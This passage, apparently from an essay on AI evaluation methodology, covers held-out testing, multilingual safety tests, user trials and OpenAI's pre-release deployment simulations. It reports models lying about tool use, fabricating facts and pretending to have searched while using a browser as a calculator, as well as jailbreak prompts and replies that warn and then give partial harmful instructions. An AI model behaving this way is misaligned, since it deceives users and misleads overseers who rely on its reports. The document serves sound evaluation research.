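A tester can reduce some of these problems by first listing contexts within the domain that the developer intends to claim, divided along the facets that matter most, and then drawing from that list at random. Random drawing stops anyone from choosing contexts that make the system look good, though it doesn't make an unusual context any more predictable.

Someone other than the developers then collects the questions and keeps them. The developers can know the full list of contexts but not which ones the tester drew. If they learned that the test included tax questions in Kiswahili, they might add Kiswahili tax documents to the training data. This would help Kiswahili-speaking taxpayers, but the score in that context would no longer be evidence about the contexts the tester didn't draw.

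Before the test, the developer freezes the model. For a product, that includes the system prompt, tools, safeguards and token budget as well as the weights. The tester fixes the scoring rules at the same time. Otherwise it is too easy to decide, after a bad result in one context, that the questions from that context were unfair.

The test needs several runs of each question and graders who work equally well in every context. A language model that grades English answers well and Telugu answers badly would make performance appear to differ between the languages even if it didn't. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calls statistical tests on an AI judge's raw scores the most dangerous choice evaluators make, so human graders should check a sample from each context.

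The tester can check the interval by leaving out one context at a time and predicting its score from the rest. In the example, the worst context scored 70%. The other seven average 81.4% and give an interval of 69% to 94%, so the worst score falls just inside. If two or three of the eight scores fell outside their intervals, the assumption of exchangeability would be doubtful.

Leave-one-context-out testing more often means developing a system on all the contexts but one, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this until each has served as the test. The Dutch heart-valve study did this with five hospitals. Developers won't pretrain a frontier model once for each context, but they can use this method on parts that are easier to change. For example, they could tune a filter for harmful requests on seven languages, test it on an eighth, and repeat this until each language has served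 as the test. The developers will have seen every context by the end, so this doesn't replace a blind test, but it can warn them that a blind test is likely to go badly.

The results should include the score for every context, the spread, and the worst context. The worst score is partly bad luck. If the model's true accuracy were 80% in all eight contexts, the lowest of the eight scores would still average about 77.5% with 500 questions in each. The tester should therefore retest the worst context with new questions before anyone relies on its exact score.

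Finally, the tester retires the set, because once developers use the results to improve the model, the contexts become development data. Just picking the version with the highest score can inflate the result. If a developer tried 20 equally good versions on one 500-question set and their errors were independent, the best would score about 3 points above its true accuracy. Old sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but each major release needs new ones, and creating them is probably the most expensive part of the design.

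### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. Researchers publish benchmarks, people copy the questions into papers and forums, and developers train on text from the web. Deleting exact copies from the training data doesn't remove translations or paraphrases. An agent with a web browser can also find answers during the test. Partly for this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends benchmarks that can generate new versions of a task.

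It is harder to keep a whole context out of the training data than a single question. The developers of a pneumonia model know which hospitals supplied their X-rays, so they can test it on X-rays from other hospitals. But a model trained on much of the public web has almost certainly seen something about Kenyan tenancy law, for example, so its developer can't claim to have held that context out.

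A model's earlier exposure to a test context matters less than it may seem to, because some of what it has seen will help its users too. If it learned Kenyan tenancy law from the web, it will still know that law when a tenant in Nairobi asks about a deposit, whereas a memorised answer to a test question won't help the tenant. So for a general-purpose model, a context can reasonably count as held out if the test questions are new and the developers did not use data collected for that context to train, adjust or select the model. This is a weaker condition than external validation in medicine. It allows a forecast for contexts the model has read about as much as the tested ones, but it doesn't test how the model copes with something unfamiliar.

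Testers can get new questions by keeping data private or by using events that happened after training ended. But new questions from the same source still test the same context. Chen and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K suggest that a private set of similar questions can detect memorised answers, but not a skill that is limited to that kind of question.

### NIST's blind data

NIST started a programme of blind tests in July 2026, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under its road map (NIST, 2026), people with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models in a sequestered environment so that the data can't enter anyone's training set. It plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to have hundreds of tests.

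According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

This arrangement deals well with contamination, but it doesn't produce a random sample of contexts. In the early phases, NIST will select data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects from them. That is a sensible way to start a programme, but the spread of results across these tests would be a poor basis for forecasting the result of the next one. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though NIST thinks some generalization may be possible once there are many datasets.

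### Running or rewording the same task

The smallest possible change of context is to give a model the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much this matters for agents. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier version of their study, which covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

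The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. The researchers ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

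They measured the consistency of outcomes as:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each succeeding in 60% of all their runs. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks (p = 1) and never the rest (p = 0), so its consistency is 1. The second completes each task in 60% of runs (p = 0.6), so its consistency is 0.04. Only the first agent's owner can work out which tasks not to give it.

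Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, though how much varied widely between models. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

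The measure of robustness to rewording probably exaggerates the problem a little. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so chance can lower the score but can't raise it above 1. A model unaffected by wording would therefore still average slightly below 1, especially on only 26 tasks. The researchers also used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

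These changes don't amount to a new deployment context, but they show why a tester can't rely on one run per question. A single run can make an inconsistent agent look better or worse in a context than it is. The disagreement between GAIA and τ-bench is also a small example of spread between contexts. Predicting results on a third benchmark from these two is no more reliable than predicting results in a third language from two others.

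### The same prompts in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison that varied the language. Singapore's government AI institute led the exercise, joined by government institutes and other official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages.

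The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated these into the other languages, sometimes only in part, and produced over 6,000 new prompts. An AI judge assessed whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators checked its assessments.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese. But every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English result for both models. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest against intellectual property violations.

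Using the same prompts in every language helps isolate the effect of language, but it limits the test. Someone in Kenya might never make the requests in the English prompts, and the translations sometimes kept English names or references to Japanese media figures. The reported results come from one run per language, although three preliminary runs in English and two in Japanese were reasonably consistent.

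The models also refused differently in different languages. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, among others, they sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a direct "no". A rule that looks for an English-style refusal could count a warning followed by harmful instructions as safe and a polite deflection as unsafe. Hospitals had a similar problem with the definition of sepsis.

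The exercise only partly meets the conditions for a held-out test. The translations were new, but the English originals came from existing datasets. The institutes chose languages in which they had fluent staff, so the ten languages are not a random sample, and the results are weak evidence about another language with much less text online. The institutes have since put the datasets in a public repository, which lets others repeat the work but means the prompts can no longer serve as held-out data.

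*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the institutes divided the work. Kenya's team annotated and analysed the Kiswahili responses but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. This seems like a missed opportunity, because Kenyan evaluators are more likely than Singaporean ones to know what people ask a model in Kiswahili.

### Whether rankings carry over

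Some readers of a benchmark only want to know which of two systems is better. They could skip most of this work if the order stayed the same in every context. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually direct test of whether it does, from a competition to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment.

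All entries used the same language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In the planning track, teams could change how the agent planned its work, and in the execution track, they could change how it carried out a fixed plan. Teams developed their entries with feedback from 11 scenarios. The organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with types of equipment that had not appeared in the first set.

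| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average score on the first 11 scenarios | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average score on the hidden 11 | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The planning entries kept much of their order but lost 11 points on average. The execution entries lost almost nothing on average, but their order changed completely. Average scores and rankings can therefore fail separately, so checking one isn't enough. Some of the drop in planning was predictable because the organisers had picked each team's highest score from the first phase.

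Eleven scenarios are too few to support the conclusion of Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that the first execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance. Each scenario is worth about 9 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points. The leading execution entry's fall from 72.7% to 45.5% is a difference of three scenarios. Because every entry used the same language model, the real differences between them may also have been small. Noise this large could hide a ranking that does carry over.

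The scoring was fragile in other ways. In the planning track, an entry that was essentially the organisers' starter template tied for the highest score on the first 11 scenarios. When the researchers recalculated the final ranking under 80 combinations of scoring weights, the official winner came first in only 44% of them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists further influences on agent rankings, including the sample of tasks, the judge and the way testers construct the held-out set. It suggests splitting the variance into components to see whether one agent is really better or just suited to those tasks.

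Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose testing rankings by leaving out one context at a time. A tester would rank agents on five of a benchmark's six subsets, such as chillers and hydraulic pumps, compare that ranking with the one on the sixth, and repeat until each subset has been left out once. They would also test rankings on new scenarios from familiar subsets and on reworded versions of old scenarios. They commit to giving up their position unless it meets all four of their conditions, one of which is that rank correlations stay below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.

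They have not run this experiment. They estimate that the execution correlation could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. They call this only suggestive, which is hard to reconcile with counting it as partial support for their position. Their other evidence is somewhat better. They cite rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six agent benchmarks, and an agent that passed 84.1% of maintenance scenarios about bearings but 42.7% of those about motors, in the same format.

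For a release decision, a model's score usually matters more than its rank, because the best model available may still be unsafe in one context. A customer choosing between two models can apply the prediction interval to the difference between their scores. Suppose the first model beats the second by an average of 3 points across eight contexts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The interval for the difference in a ninth context is 3 ± 2.36 × 2 × √(1 + 1/8), or −2 to 8 points. The first model would probably be better there too, but it could be slightly worse.

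## People and workflow as part of what is tested

A held-out test can sample deployment contexts well and still leave out the people in them. In a test, the tester writes the questions and a grader reads the answers, whereas in deployment users decide what to tell the model, whether to believe its reply and what to do about it. A model that does well alone can therefore do badly with its users. One of the clearest early examples comes from eye clinics in Thailand.

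### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can blind patients if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a model that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

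For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried the model. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images it rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload images to a remote server, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to screening ten patients in two hours.

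Rejected images can cause more than twice as many needless trips to a specialist as the model's mistakes do. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. For both sick and healthy people, the model rejects 20% of images and classifies 90% of the rest correctly. It wrongly flags 72 healthy people, and its rejections send another 180 healthy people to a specialist. The rejections also send away 20 people who have the disease, and some of them may never make the second visit.

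The team in Thailand remedied the problem by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, instead of referring everyone automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In the example, this change in procedure could prevent many of the 180 needless trips without changing any predictions.

The model itself seems to have worked well in Thai clinics. In a later prospective study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 79.2% of its positive results were correct, compared with 75.6% for retina specialists. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images still failed the quality check in prospective screening there. An external validation using only the accepted images would have shown that the model was accurate but missed most of what bothered the nurses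 and patients.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The user of a general-purpose model has to supply a description instead of a photograph, and no quality check rejects a bad one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people do this. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

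The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
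|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In each of the three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of identifying one. About 43% of answers on the course of action were right, with no significant difference between the chatbot and control groups.

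The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than on their own, partly because they had less information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also often failed to pick out the good suggestions, listing a relevant condition after at most about half of the conversations in which a model had named one.

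The models also contributed to the second loss. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of them were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

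Command R+ was the worst model at naming conditions on its own but did best in conversation with participants. The margins of error are about six points, so this may be chance, but nothing in the table suggests that models that score higher on their own do better in conversation. The researchers also compared the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics with participants' results. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 pairs of model and scenario, and the two were largely uncorrelated. A developer therefore couldn't predict how users would do by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

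Simulated users are a cheap substitute for human participants, and agent benchmarks such as τ-bench already rely on them. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant. The simulated users scored higher than people and did not reproduce the variation between them, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. A language model playing a patient probably reports the symptoms in the script more fully than a worried person would.

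The participants weren't ill, however. They were reading about someone else's symptoms, and a person who had those symptoms might describe them better or worse. The control group did the same artificial task, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

Even trained professionals can do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite two studies that found this, one of radiologists and one of physicians. The people who use a model are therefore part of the context even when they are all experts.

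### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers should be better placed than patients, since they know their task and can run the code to see whether it works. METR tested experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

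In a trial of developers working on projects they knew extremely well, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial among those whose results were surprising in light of benchmark scores. The slowdown may not extend to beginners or unfamiliar projects. The more general lesson seems to be that users can misjudge whether AI saved them time, which matters because many evaluations of AI products depend on asking users whether the product helped.

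METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable for two reasons. Some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and recruiting a control group gets harder as a tool becomes more useful. In addition, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true saving may well be larger.

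### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues studied added risk instead of benefit. Models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, and governments and AI companies worry that the models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests in public products.

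Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could make as many attempts as they wanted. Their only instruction was on safety, plus a general lesson on using language models. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. In growing cells, the easiest of the three, 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). People with models also reached that goal about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a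 statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The conversations suggest why strong benchmark scores didn't carry over. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups asked for the right ones about equally often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

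How reassuring this result is depends on how many people could have succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three. A null result is a good reason for a health service not to buy a chatbot for patients yet, but a null result from nine successes gives a developer very little evidence that a model won't help people do something dangerous. The pooled estimate is more informative because it makes a several-fold increase for novices like these unlikely, but it depends on an analysis the researchers didn't plan in advance.

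The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find, and they broke the work into separate tasks. But a determined person could practise with the models for longer or build better tools around them.

### What a trial can claim, and for how long

Participants in the biology trial attended 37 sessions on average and worked more than 22,000 hours in total. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. Bean and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2025 and published it the following February, when GPT-4o was almost two years old. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait for trials this long before each release, and the models in both trials are now well behind the ones companies are testing.

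The models can change during a trial. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the biology trial ended, and the researchers gave the AI group access to it. This kept the group's access closer to what a real user would have, but it means the result reflects a mixture of models.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes 33 guidelines for such studies. Under its guidelines on scope, researchers should distinguish the people they studied from the population they want to describe, specify both groups' expertise and experience with AI, and say when readers should not extrapolate. Its template for claims, applied to the biology trial, would give something like this: among novices near Boston, access to mid-2025 models without safety classifiers changed the share who completed the central tasks within eight weeks from 6.6% with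 the internet alone to 5.2% (risk ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62), and any claim about newer models, better-trained users or other laboratories needs more evidence.

That sentence is much harder to misuse than "AI does not help novices". It also makes clear that the trial took place at a single site. With k = 1 in the prediction interval, the trial provides no estimate of how much the effect varies between places, however many people take part.

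The guidelines are voluntary, and some would make trials slower. They recommend a threshold of P below 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05, which requires roughly 70% more participants for the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times the sample needed for the overall effect. These rules are statistically sound, but larger trials usually take longer, so the models they test will be older when the results are reported. The paper acknowledges that AI changes faster than trials can run, and that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

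Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before, or without it

The choice of baseline, "before" AI or "without" it, can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose nobody in the biology trial could have grown the cells on the first day. By the end, 68.8% of the group with models could, so a before-and-after comparison would put the models' effect at 69 points. But 55.3% of the group without models had also learned to do it, so the difference between the groups was 13.5 points. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow either baseline, "before" for lasting changes and "without" for immediate help. Both require a control group, because people also learn without AI.

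They support their claim that benchmark performance doesn't reliably match utility with 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software. They call the gap systematic, but a collection of failures, like Reynolds's counterexamples, can't show how often benchmark results are misleading. They also recommend simulated users as one way to make their approach affordable. Given Bean and colleagues' result, anyone who uses simulated users should first compare them with real people on the same task.

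A more practical compromise might be to keep one small trial ready and rerun it with each major model, using the same tasks and similar participants. Each run would be too imprecise to settle much, but after several the developer would know whether users perform better when the model itself scores higher. Miller and colleagues found this kind of relationship between many pairs of benchmarks, but nobody yet has enough trials to look for it between model scores and user performance.

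### Whether newer models need less from their users

A natural objection is that these failures came from old models. On this view, a better chatbot would ask the patient with the headache how quickly it came on, and would give the same urgent advice to two people with the same symptoms. A better biology assistant would get the DNA sequences right. Hong and colleagues point to newer tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they expect people to get better at using models.

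METR's follow-up is the best evidence for the reply. In the first trial, AI use measurably slowed the returning developers down. About a year later it probably saved them time, and bias in the later trial most likely makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But the developers had also gained a year's practice with AI, so the change isn't due to the models alone.

Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.2 on scientific scenarios also seems to support this, but it relied on participants' guesses about working without the model. METR's first trial showed how wrong such guesses can be, even though its developers knew their own work far better than Anthropic's participants could know what they would have done without Mythos.

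Neither Bean and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested a model released after August 2025, so their numbers should not be used as estimates for current models. That doesn't mean the gap between model and user has closed. In the biology trial, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and a more capable model won't by itself show someone how healthy cells look under a microscope. A better model should help most where the trouble came from errors in its replies or a lack of questions to the user, and least where the user lacks a physical skill or can't judge the answer.

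Agents change what users have to do. A user who gives a coding agent one instruction and returns an hour later needs little skill in prompting, but has far more work to check than one who reads each reply. So a test of such a product should measure both how often it makes mistakes and whether users notice them.

If newer models do need less skill from their users, they would be more useful to the patient with the headache, but they would also increase biosecurity risk. A model that can draw the right details out of a confused patient can probably do the same with an untrained person in a laboratory. The stronger the case that newer models need less skill, the less anyone can rely on the biology trial's null result, and the more urgent it is to repeat the trial with current models.

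## Replaying real conversations before release

A trial with real users can take longer than the time between two model releases. Hospitals have a quicker way to test a model on real cases without putting patients at risk, called a silent trial. Staff connect the model to the hospital's systems and run it on patients as they arrive, but nobody treating those patients sees its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a hospital can use such a trial to set alert thresholds and test the workflow as well as measure accuracy.

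### A kidney model in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection. The team then ran it silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidney scans from 150 children. Its AUC there was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

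The children in the trial were younger than those in the training data, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. But adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.84 without age or side. Because they had used the trial data to repair the model, they needed another silent trial to test the repair. A version retrained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.92 on 711 further scans, though it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that weren't blocked.

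*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reviewing differences between the patients beforehand could have saved time. That seems doubtful in this case, because age and side explained little of the drop, and reviewing the patients would not have revealed the file format. A silent trial tests everything between the scanner and the prediction, including parts that nobody thought to check.

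It can also be fairly simple to run. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at GOSH, a children's hospital in London, predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. They stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual stays.

A silent trial can't show what doctors would do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure accuracy and technical reliability but can't directly establish that a model reduces pathologists' workload. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends a further study in which clinicians see the output.

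Hospitals also lack an agreed way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found no formal guidelines and that some trials used measures with no clinical value. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) also describes this stage of testing as conceptually unsettled.

### From patients to conversations

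A hidden prediction doesn't change how long a child stays in hospital, so researchers can wait and compare it with the actual length of stay. In a chat, however, the user's next message depends on the reply, and often no later event shows whether the reply was good. A developer can still take a real conversation, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and grade it without showing it to any user.

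Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call replaying real conversations before release "deployment simulation" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For example, OpenAI could use conversations people had with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave.

It first draws user messages at random from those conversations. If it draws the third user message of a conversation about a trip to Lisbon, it keeps everything through that message and deletes the rest, leaving an opening of three user messages and two replies from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

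An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then freeze the measurement by fixing the instructions for a grader, another language model that labels each reply. For each behaviour, they calculate:

forecast rate = (replies with the behaviour + ½) / (all replies + 1)

The extra half keeps the forecast above zero. If the behaviour appears in none of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

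After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecast. Keeping the graders the same prevents a stricter grader from making misbehaviour appear to rise when it hasn't. But if a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

The openings come from real people, so they include incomplete messages like those Bean and colleagues' participants wrote. But the simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the user understood the answer or what they asked next. In the earlier example of tax questions, a simulation based on the old model's traffic would forecast errors in 1.8% of replies (2 out of 110). The more inviting new model would actually make errors in 4.4% (7 out of 160), because people would ask it more follow-up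 questions. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Off-policy evaluation, a retrospective method in medicine, has a similar aim. It uses existing records to estimate how patients would have fared if the AI had influenced their care. Joshi and colleagues recommend it alongside silent trials but warn that it requires assumptions that may not hold.

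### Forecasts for three launches

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Each forecast required conversations with an earlier model, so the four deployments yielded forecasts for three launches. The forecasts covered 20 behaviours, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and inventing tool results.

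The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but it would be more exact to say that the researchers made the 20 April forecasts after release without having seen the outcomes.

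The table gives six of the 20 behaviours, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

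Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

Across all three launches, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are well over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for each.

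### Predicting the direction of change

Simulation does better at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and the three launches, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, so most of this result is retrospective.

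The two methods disagreed in five cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of these involved extremist content. Every model had scored zero on the Challenging Prompts for that category, so the researchers counted the prompts' prediction as a tie and therefore wrong. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Simulation's advantage is probably real but smaller than in the headline figures. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

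The direction of a change is also easier to predict than the rate itself. The test compares simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For example, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the predicted direction was correct.

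To forecast the rates themselves from Challenging Prompts scores, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and real rates of earlier models. Simulation was more accurate for six of nine kinds of content. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the forecast from the line was 0.7 incidents per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the forecast from simulation was 12.0. Evidently, a model can stop failing on old problem prompts without failing much less often in general use. But each line was fitted to only three earlier models, so Challenging Prompts might give better forecasts after more launches.

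### Against the forecast that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that simulation would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same, and the evidence did not support this. The registered test gave each forecast a score:

score = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate, and a lower score is better. Simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66).

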